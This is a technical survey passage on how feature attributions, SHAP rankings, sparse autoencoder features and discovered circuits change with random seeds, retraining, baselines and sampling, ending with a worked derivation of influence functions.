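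The difference between tasks also appeared on real text. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts (99.8% accuracy) than for models that separated French news articles from opinion pieces (about 96%). Specialist vocabulary probably makes the abstracts easier to classify, as Loncour and colleagues suggest, but the articles were also more than twice as long and in a different language.

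Caraker and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model, with five random seeds to classify texts as positive or negative. They scored each word by the attention it received. The order of neighbouring words by score was unstable in 14.5% of pairs, including "not" and "bad". With only five models, a pair counted as unstable if even one model ordered it differently from the rest.

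### Explanation change as sensitivity times distance

Retraining changes an explanation by changing the model's weights, so it helps to separate how far the weights move from how much the explanation responds. Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, did this for gradient explanations. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights before and after retraining. Then

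average over x of ‖∇ₓf(x; θ₁) − ∇ₓf(x; θ₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

Here L is the average size of ∇_θ∇ₓf, the rate at which the gradient explanation changes as the weights change. The average runs over inputs and over all points on the straight line from θ₁ to θ₂. The bound follows from adding up the small changes in the explanation along that line:

∇ₓf(x; θ₂) − ∇ₓf(x; θ₁) = ∫₀¹ ∇_θ∇ₓf(x; θ₁ + t(θ₂ − θ₁)) (θ₂ − θ₁) dt

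This bound has the same form as the Hessian bound of Dombrowski and colleagues, but with a change in the weights instead of the input. A model can be robust by one bound and not by the other. For example, a linear model's gradient explanation never changes with the input, but L is 1, so retraining changes the explanation by exactly as much as it changes the weights.

For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, Meyer and colleagues show that L is at most the size of the weights plus a term that grows with the curvature of the activation function. They also bound the distance the weights move when a developer fine-tunes a model on slightly different data. Up to a small constant, that distance is at most

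√(Lₓ · d(D₁, D₂) / γ)

where d is the distance between the old and new datasets, Lₓ measures how sharply the first model responds to its inputs, and γ is the strength of weight decay.

This last result assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the solution and that training always finds a unique minimum. A new seed matters because a network has many minima, so the second assumption rules out its effect. The bound on the explanation doesn't have this restriction, but it can be very loose. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs and explanations unchanged but may move its weight vector a long way. Meyer and colleagues present the bounds as a guide to which training choices should help, not as numerical estimates.

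To test the predictions, they trained small networks on World Health Organization data from before 2012, then updated each one with the full dataset, once by fine-tuning it and once by retraining it from its initial weights.

| Weight decay | Weights moved, fine-tuned | Explanation moved, fine-tuned | Weights moved, retrained | Explanation moved, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0.201 | 3.97 | 0.295 |
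| 0.001 | 1.53 | 0.122 | 3.50 | 0.150 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 1.79 | 0.003 |

Stronger weight decay reduced both kinds of movement. Part of the fall in the explanation columns may occur only because weight decay can shrink the gradients, and smaller vectors have smaller differences. However, stronger weight decay also improved top-5 agreement, which ignores the overall scale. The table also shows that the bound can be loose. With a weight decay of 0.001, retraining moved the weights 2.3 times as far as fine-tuning but moved the explanation only 1.2 times as far.

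Replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 5) also cut the explanation change after retraining, from 0.150 to 0.076. High learning rates, small batches and longer training of the original model made explanations less stable. Meyer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible, with the smoothest activation and the strongest weight decay that don't hurt accuracy.

The explanation method made an even larger difference. One experiment compared the network's five highest-scored features before and after it was retrained on HELOC home-equity data with a little added noise.

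| Method | Average share of top five kept, with the same sign | Inputs for which all five stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 55% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 7% |
| Kernel SHAP | 70% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 90% |

SmoothGrad's lead is less reassuring because, in the test by Kiourti and colleagues, it was among the most robust methods and the least faithful. The other figures probably understate how much explanations change in practice, because Meyer and colleagues reused the same initial weights every time. They did so because they already knew that a new seed would change the attributions.

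### Many models fit the data equally well

A new seed can change an explanation without changing accuracy because many different models fit the same data about equally well, and the seed helps determine which one training produces. Statisticians call this collection of models the Rashomon set, defined as every model whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the best achievable loss.

A small example shows what makes the set wide. Let x₁ be an applicant's income and x₂ the debt-to-income ratio with its sign reversed, so that higher is better for both. Scale each to have variance 1, and let their correlation be ρ. Suppose the best linear model is 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. Moving an amount t of weight from one feature to the other gives

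(0.7 + t)x₁ + (0.3 − t)x₂

and raises the mean squared error by t² times the variance of x₁ − x₂, which is 2t²(1 − ρ). If we tolerate an increase of 0.01, the weight on income can lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Correlation | Weight on income | Can the debt ratio rank first? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 to 0.77 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.54 to 0.86 | No |
| 0.98 | 0.20 to 1.20 | Yes |

Correlation widens the range of weights because the two features can substitute for each other. But the ranking flips only if that range includes equal weights, which also depends on how close the best weights are to each other. If the best weights had been 0.5 and 0.5, the ranking could have flipped even without correlation.

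Real data follow the same pattern. On Lending Club loans, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs of features. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. In a breast tumour dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed between 48% of pairs of models.

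### The impossibility proof

The theorem that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete has a short proof. Write φⱼ(f) for the importance of feature j in model f. The three properties are:

- Faithful: the ranking puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

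The proof assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, the class contains a model f with φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and a model f′ with φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′). Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking has all three properties.

1. Because it is complete, it puts either j above k or k above j. Say it puts j above k.
2. Because it is stable, it also puts j above k for f′.
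3. Because it is faithful to f′, it must put k above j, which is a contradiction.
4. If it had put k above j instead, the same argument with f would give a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. None of the four steps uses correlation, which matters only because it makes the assumption likely to hold. Whether the result applies in practice therefore depends on whether the models a developer might train disagree about the order.

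Explanations must change across retrained models when features are perfectly interchangeable. If the data treat features j and k identically and the training procedure doesn't favor either one, each ranks above the other in half of the training runs, leaving aside exact ties. Any fixed order is therefore wrong for half the models. Real features are rarely this interchangeable, and the theorem's definition of stability is so strict that a ranking that matched 999 out of 1,000 models would still fail it.

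A developer can also avoid seed effects by removing the randomness from training. XGBoost, a popular program for building models from decision trees, can train each tree on a random part of the data. When Caraker and colleagues left this sampling off, all 50 seeds produced the same ranking. But when they fixed the seed and trained on different 80% samples of the rows, 45 pairs of features were unstable.

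### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues estimated how often feature rankings flip in practice by training 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, with random sampling turned on and only the seed changing. They examined pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if its less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models' rankings. Fifty-two of the datasets (68%) had at least one unstable pair.

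The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a dataset counts toward the rate if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with more features have many more pairs.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound, since 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But a sample of 20 can also make a stable pair look unstable. If 5% of models rank a pair in the minority order in the long run, that pair has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold in a sample of 20, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily count as unstable by chance. The 68% figure is best read as the share of benchmark datasets where some ranking of correlated features probably depends on the seed, a much weaker claim than that 68% of rankings do.

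The share of unstable pairs within a dataset is more informative, and it depends on what else changes with the seed. The breast tumour data have 30 features and so 435 pairs. Caraker and colleagues first gave each of 50 models its own split into training and test examples, and 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. When every model had the same training data and test set, which gives a better estimate of the effect of the seed alone, the number fell to 102 (23%). They attribute the difference to the changing test sets, but a new split also changes the training examples, so both probably contributed.

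Explanations of neural networks were less stable on the same dataset, with 87% of pairs unstable. Those explanations came from a version of SHAP that uses random sampling, which could have caused some of the flips. To check, Caraker and colleagues explained a single network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

All these figures average importance over many inputs, but a refused applicant receives a single explanation. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models and identified the main reason for each refusal. Among 6,602 refused applicants, 43% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models.

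### Why boosted trees favour one feature

XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose the first tree happens to split on income rather than the debt ratio. That split removes most of the signal the two features share, but it captures only part of income's signal, so income predicts the remaining errors slightly better than the debt ratio does. Later trees can then keep splitting on income.

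In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) varied the number of trees. In a group of five equally important features, the top feature's share of importance grew steadily as they added trees to a single model. That share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results. Since the five features were equally important, training a bigger single model made the explanation more arbitrary.

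*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a formula for the size of this effect. If T is the number of trees, the favoured feature receives T/(2 − ρ²) splits and a correlated rival receives (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If importance is proportional to the number of splits, the ratio between them is

1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.8, the favoured feature should look 2.78 times as important as its equal. The formula assumes that the model extracts all of a feature's signal when it splits on it. A single split only divides the data into two groups, and for a normally distributed feature the best split captures a fraction 2/π of the variance, or about 64%. The corrected ratio is

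1 / (1 − αρ²), with α = 2/π

which gives 1.69 at ρ = 0.8. The value of α that best fits the experiments is slightly lower, at 0.60, and gives 1.62.

The correction changes the conclusion, because the original ratio grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, while the corrected one never exceeds 2.75. Caraker and colleagues measured the ratio of split counts directly, so both formulas can be compared with the data.

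| Correlation | Original formula | Corrected formula | Measured, one split per tree | Measured, depth 3 | Measured, depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The corrected formula works fairly well for trees with a single split, the case it describes. For trees of depth 3, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. Split counts are also an imperfect stand-in for SHAP values, especially in deep trees. The paper describes its formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, but this overstates the accuracy of the original formula at high correlations.

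### Averaging over many models

If chance determines which features each training run relies on most, averaging over many runs should cancel out its effect. Caraker and colleagues call their version of this DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The full procedure trains 200 XGBoost models with varied hyperparameters and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the features. It discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values. A simpler alternative is to train the same model with different seeds and average the results.

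The benefit follows from ordinary sampling theory. Let Δ be the true average gap in importance between two features, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one model to the next. The average over M independent models puts the features in the wrong order with probability of about

Φ(−Δ√M / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this below 5% requires M ≥ 2.71σ²/Δ². The recommended minimum of 25 models is therefore enough when the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation.

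Some pairs of features need many more models. For perimeter and area in the tumour data, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula gives about 120 models. Caraker and colleagues found that the order flipped 45% of the time with one model and 30% of the time with 25. They report no flips with 50, but they had only 50 models, so every average used the same ones. The formula predicts an error rate of about 14% for 50 fresh models. If two features are exactly equal, no number of models will settle their order, and they should be reported as tied.

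Caraker and colleagues measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between the feature rankings from 50 repetitions of each procedure.

| Data | Best single model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated, nonlinear, ρ = 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumours | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
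| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Simply averaging over seeds produced most of the gain on the tumour data. The single-model baseline was also unusually unstable because each repetition chose the best of 30 models with different hyperparameters, and changing hyperparameters can also change the explanation. On the simulated data, DASH also scored higher on accuracy, but the paper defined the correct answer as an equal split within each correlated group, which averaging tends to produce, as the paper acknowledges.

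Averaging over seeds or hyperparameters doesn't remove the variation that comes from the data. In a separate experiment, Caraker and colleagues paired each of seven simulated datasets with each of seven model seeds. DASH cut the variation due to the models by 86% but that due to the data by only 31%. A lender that retrains every month on new applications would still see its averaged explanations change.

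*RoSHAP* addresses that variation by refitting the model on bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the training data with replacement. For each refit, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, compute SHAP values on the examples left out of the sample and add up their absolute values to get a total Uⱼ for feature j. The feature's final score is

RoSHAPⱼ = (1 − P₀) · m² / s

where P₀ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals and s is the standard deviation. This is not a plain average. Writing m²/s as m × (m/s) shows that it multiplies a feature's strength by its consistency, so of two features with the same typical importance, the steadier one ranks higher.

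Xiang and colleagues simulated 600 examples with 1,000 features. Only ten of the features carried signal, and a single SHAP run gave essentially no importance to four of them, including the strongest. With either 10 or 1,000 refits, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten among its top 12 features, but the lowest-ranked of the ten came 317th with 10 refits and 85th with 1,000. The comparison would be stronger with many single runs, since one run could have been unlucky. The problem also appears in a real leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, where three different splits of the data produced three perfect classifiers with different top genes. Xiang and colleagues leave randomness in the model itself to future work.

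### What an averaged explanation describes

Averaging a feature's attributions over several models estimates how much models trained in this way on these data tend to rely on that feature, whereas a single attribution describes only one model. A scientist choosing which genes to study probably wants the average, because the peculiarities of one training run aren't evidence about leukaemia.

The average can also be a faithful explanation of a particular model. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the model, provided that the baseline or the rule for filling in missing features stays the same. The average of the models' attributions is therefore the attribution for the average of their outputs:

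(1/M) Σᵢ E(x, fᵢ) = E(x, (1/M) Σᵢ fᵢ)

This equality holds only for signed scores. It fails for DASH's global rankings in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which average absolute values. If a feature raises the output by 1 in one model and lowers it by 1 in another, its average absolute score is 1, but it has no effect on the averaged output.

A lender that deployed the averaged model could therefore give applicants averaged explanations that match its decisions. But Caraker and colleagues intend DASH to leave the deployed model unchanged. Suppose that model relies only on income, while half of the other models rely only on the debt ratio. The averaged explanation gives the two features equal credit. An applicant who responds by paying off a credit card would lower their debt ratio, which the deployed model ignores.

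Caraker and colleagues suggest that the averaged ranking would give lenders an explanation they could defend to regulators. That is hard to reconcile with the American rule that a creditor's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it scored. The averaged reasons would be more repeatable, but for this applicant one of them would be false. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. This combination would also suit a refusal notice better than the average alone.

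Averaging also works less well when the models have learned different functions. One model might capture the effect of income through its square and another through its interaction with debt. Caraker and colleagues note that averaging the models' attributions then adds noise instead of cancelling arbitrary choices, and they suggest this is why DASH gained almost nothing on nonlinear data with weakly correlated features.

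Using a small ensemble doesn't guarantee stable explanations either. In the Durham study, combining three DenseNets raised accuracy on the X-rays from 76% to 81% but barely changed the consistency of the explanations.

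## How much do the explanation method's own settings matter?

An explanation can also change when the model and the input stay fixed. SHAP and LIME draw random samples, so two runs can give different reasons for refusing the same applicant. Drawing more samples reduces this noise, but it doesn't remove differences caused by other settings, such as the baseline, which change what the explanation measures.

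### One applicant, two baselines

Suppose a lender scores applicants with

f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁ + 2x₂ + x₁x₂

where x₁ is income in tens of thousands of dollars and x₂ is years of credit history. An applicant at (3, 2) scores 40 points and receives a refusal. The lender could explain it by comparing this person with a typical applicant, at (4, 8), or with a typical approved applicant, at (8, 8).

The baseline supplies the value of any feature not yet revealed, and the Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the two possible orders.

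| | Baseline (4, 8) | Baseline (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither of the applicant's values | 88 | 160 |
| Score with the applicant's income only | 70 | 70 |
| Score with the applicant's history only | 52 | 100 |
| Score with both | 40 | 40 |
| Shapley value of income | −15 | −75 |
| Shapley value of history | −33 | −45 |

The main reason for the refusal is credit history in the first comparison and income in the second. Both calculations are exact. Both baselines have eight years of credit history, but the value assigned to it changes because the product term gives each year a larger effect at a higher income.

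SHAP usually fills in missing features from a background dataset of many real rows and averages over the results. If half the lender's rows are (4, 8) and half are (8, 8), the SHAP values are −45 for income and −39 for history, so income ranks first. But a small random sample may contain so few high earners that history ranks first instead. This happens about 11% of the time with 25 rows and about 0.6% of the time with 100. Whatever the sample size, the lender still has to decide whether to compare the applicant with everyone or only with approved applicants.

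### Repeated runs of SHAP

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on real data. They trained five types of model on four tabular datasets and explained the predictions mainly with Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to the model's outputs for many coalitions (sets of features that keep the applicant's values). For each test input, they ran Kernel SHAP five times, each with a new random background of 100 rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, had the least stable explanations.

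| Dataset | Top feature differs between two runs | Top feature differs somewhere in five runs | Top three differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 6% | 11% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 43% | 68% | 49% |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the top features change most easily when several have similar scores. This is plausible for the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where only 6.7% of borrowers fell seriously behind on payments and several features have small average scores. On that dataset, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

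In the German Credit data, the model gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No two of the five runs produced the same top three features for this applicant, and credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. This was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

The explanations showed almost none of this instability when measured by Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues compared each distance with a benchmark for randomly generated explanations, and the share of distances above the benchmark rounded to 0%. But the benchmark is lenient. By their formula, it is about 0.125 for the Give Me Some Credit dataset, while explanations computed with 100 random background rows were on average within 0.01 of those computed with the full background.

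Kernel SHAP has two sources of sampling noise, the background rows and the coalitions, and comparing the datasets helps to separate them. Diabetes has eight features and therefore only 256 coalitions, and the method evaluated them all. When the background also included all 313 training rows, the disagreement disappeared. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, and the method could evaluate only 1,024 of them. With all 790 training rows in the background, the top three for neural networks still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the rate from 49% to 19%.

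Hwang and colleagues compared this noise with the effect of retraining by varying the model's seed and the explanation method's seed separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, and SHAP's sampling caused more on the two large ones. The comparison used 100 background rows, so the result for the large datasets might not hold with more.

Replacing the training rows with 100 K-means cluster centres removed most of the noise, so explanations barely changed between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, their top three features differed from those of the full-background explanation in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for 100 random rows. A cluster centre can have a combination of values that no real borrower has, and a nonlinear model may treat it differently from the borrowers it represents.

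### Can a single run separate two features?

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They took 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, ran each explanation method 50 times per input, and estimated the distribution of every feature's scores. If two features have score densities p and q, their separation is

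d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The separation between two features is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features has a separation above a chosen threshold.

If two features' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, their separation is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/2σ. When the means are two standard deviations apart, the separation is 0.81. If the two scores also vary independently, a single run ranks the features in the wrong order about 8% of the time.

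For random forest models, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for every input in two of the datasets, and for 96% and 74% of inputs in the other two. DiCE, which bases its scores on counterfactual examples, was much less stable. On one dataset, random scores were at least as stable as DiCE's for 82% of inputs.

Conti and colleagues found that SHAP's scores on two datasets were practically identical in all 50 runs, which seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues. The results probably differ because Conti and colleagues kept the background dataset fixed, while Hwang and colleagues drew a new one each time. Kernel SHAP is deterministic when the background is fixed and there are enough samples to cover all the coalitions. A lender that saves and reuses its background rows would therefore get similarly repeatable scores, although another lender with different rows could get a different explanation.

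The measure is also stricter than necessary for anyone who averages several runs. In the example with a gap of two standard deviations, averaging 50 runs would shrink the noise about sevenfold and almost always give the right order, but the separation would still be 0.81. Because the measure is computed from each feature's distribution separately, it can also give a low separation to two scores that rise and fall together and never change order.

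### An earlier framework for three kinds of change

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) studies sampling noise and two other sources of disagreement between explanations. It averages the distance between E₁(x, f₁) and E₂(x, f₂) over many inputs x, where E₁ and E₂ are explanation methods and f₁ and f₂ are models. Running the same method twice on the same model measures sampling noise. Changing only the model measures the effect of retraining, and changing only the method measures disagreement between methods.

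They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news articles, varying only the initial weights. The average distance between repeated Kernel SHAP explanations depended heavily on the number of samples:

| Dataset | Features | 25 samples | 50 samples | 75 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry beans | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Breast tumours | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
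| Radar signals | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.20 |

The enormous values probably arise because Kernel SHAP's regression has about one unknown per feature, and 25 samples can't determine 30 unknowns. Yet 25 was the default in Captum, the software library Müller and colleagues used. They recommend tuning the number of samples for each model, because the number needed varied between networks trained on the same data.

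Networks trained from different initial weights had nearly identical outputs but a wide range of explanations, as in the retraining studies. Changing the method also changed the explanation, but no single pair of methods disagreed most on every dataset and measure. More samples wouldn't remove the disagreement between methods, because they measure different things.

### Sparse autoencoders

Some explanation methods have a training run of their own, and so a random seed of their own. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break down a language model's activations, the vector h of numbers that the model computes at one layer for each piece of text. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths zᵢ, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds h from one direction dᵢ per feature:

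h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the list sparse. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to adverbs of frequency, for instance.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. They matched the features one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 on Llama 3 8B.

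Chance can't explain the 30% overlap, because two random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. But many of the unshared features also looked meaningful. One that had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well. A researcher who found it could easily take it for a basic part of how the model works.

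*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same protocol to an autoencoder with 15 features and found that 93.3% matched on average across five seeds. The smaller size probably explains much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more sharing in smaller dictionaries. But Venhoff and colleagues also used a different model and averaged its activations over whole sentences, which may have raised the match rate too. Their result supports a short list of broad reasoning behaviours, but not the thousands of specific features that larger autoencoders produce.

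Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the large run's, but only 2% of features matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

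In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with a different seed. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most features came back either nearly always or almost never. The results are partly reassuring because removing the unstable features hurt reconstruction far less than removing the stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

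The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, although the individual directions changed. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). The directions within each set are perpendicular, and both sets span the same space. But no similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other exceeds 0.67, so the matching rule would count every feature as different. A label attached to a single direction would therefore not be reproducible, even though the region is.

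### Circuits

Circuit discovery looks for the connections inside a model that produce a particular behaviour. The usual procedure scores each connection by how much the output changes when its signal is replaced with the one from an altered prompt, averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the stability of the resulting circuits by their intersection over union, which averaged 0.56 for circuits from bootstrap samples of the same prompts.

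Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one test on a version of Llama, the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.07, but both circuits were tiny. One had nine connections, the other had six, and they shared one.

Better estimation can reduce sampling noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that the overlap between circuits in image models rose steadily as the number of images increased from 8 to 128. *Certified Circuits* (2026) introduces a procedure that uses 1,000 random deletion masks per run and reaches an average overlap of 0.97 across 40 seeds.

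Adding prompts doesn't help if the model uses different circuits for different wordings. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found two groups of sentence templates for the same grammar task whose circuits in GPT-2 had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues had reported an overlap of about 0.80 after paraphrasing. The results may be compatible, because an average over many wordings can be stable without describing how the model handles any one of them.

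The largest test of settings, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, for a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. This figure overstates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, which by itself limits the overlap to 4%.

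Mahale also turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file with a regulator, giving the circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Pairs of statements differed 73% of the time. Among circuits of equal size, the stated location differed 27% of the time. Fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered the 73% rate to 59%, while fixing the seed, which selected the prompts, made almost no difference.

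*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explores whether different circuits could still be equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected from their accuracies alone, so the circuits were not interchangeable in this model and on this task.

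## How does an influence function measure an explanation's dependence on training data?

An influence function estimates how a trained model, or anything calculated from it, would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians began using such measures in the 1970s to find observations with an unusually large effect on a fitted model. Koh and Liang adapted the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), as a substitute for leave-one-out retraining.

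### Deriving the formula

Training chooses the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

If we give one training example z a little extra weight ε, the model's new weights θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). We want to know how fast θ_ε changes with ε.

1. The slope of the new objective is zero at its minimum, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
2. This is true for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is also zero: [∇²R(θ_ε) + ε∇²L(z, θ_ε)] dθ_ε/dε + ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
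3. At ε = 0 this becomes H dθ_ε/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H = ∇²R(θ̂). This Hessian contains second derivatives with respect to the weights, not the inputs.
4. Solving for the rate of change gives

dθ_ε/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction and strength of the example's push on the weights, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the rest of the data. If the average loss is nearly flat in some direction, even a weak push in that direction can move the weights a long way.

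Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n:

θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Papers scale ε differently. For example, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) divides ε by n, so removal corresponds to ε = −1, but the estimate for removal is the same.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth enough to have second derivatives, that training has reached a unique minimum, and that the change is small. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a smooth loss and a unique minimum. Neural networks usually have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one, so the estimates can be much less accurate for them.

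Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a misclassified image matched closely. For a small convolutional network that hadn't fully converged, the correlation was 0.86. However, they retrained the network from its existing weights, so this test didn't measure the effect of a new random seed.

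### A three-point example

Suppose we fit y = wx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1.5). The slope w is a complete explanation of this model, since it gives the change in output per unit of x. The fitted slope is

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 + 1 − 3) / (1 + 1 + 4) = −0.167

so the explanation is that y falls as x rises. How much does that depend on the third point?

With the loss ½(y − wx)², the Hessian is the average of x², which is 2. The third point lies 1.167 below the fitted line, so its loss gradient is 2 × 1.167 = 2.333. The estimated effect of removing this point is therefore to raise the slope by ⅓ × 2.333/2 = 0.389, to 0.222. Refitting to the other two points gives a slope of 1.00.

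| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated slope | Slope after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | −0.361 | −0.40 |
| (2, −1.5) | 2/3 | 0.222 | 1.00 |

The estimate correctly predicts that the slope changes sign, but the actual change is 1.167, three times the estimate. The error comes from using a Hessian that still includes the third point. Removing that point reduces Σx² from 6 to 2, which cuts the curvature of the loss to a third.

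Leverage measures this effect. In this model, an example's leverage is h = x²/Σx², its share of the total curvature. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, give the exact formula for linear regression with any number of features:

ŵ − ŵ₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

where X contains the training inputs, rᵢ is the example's residual (its actual value minus its predicted value) and hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. Without the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ), this is the influence estimate. They use the formula to limit how far a recourse recommendation's score can move when someone withdraws their data.

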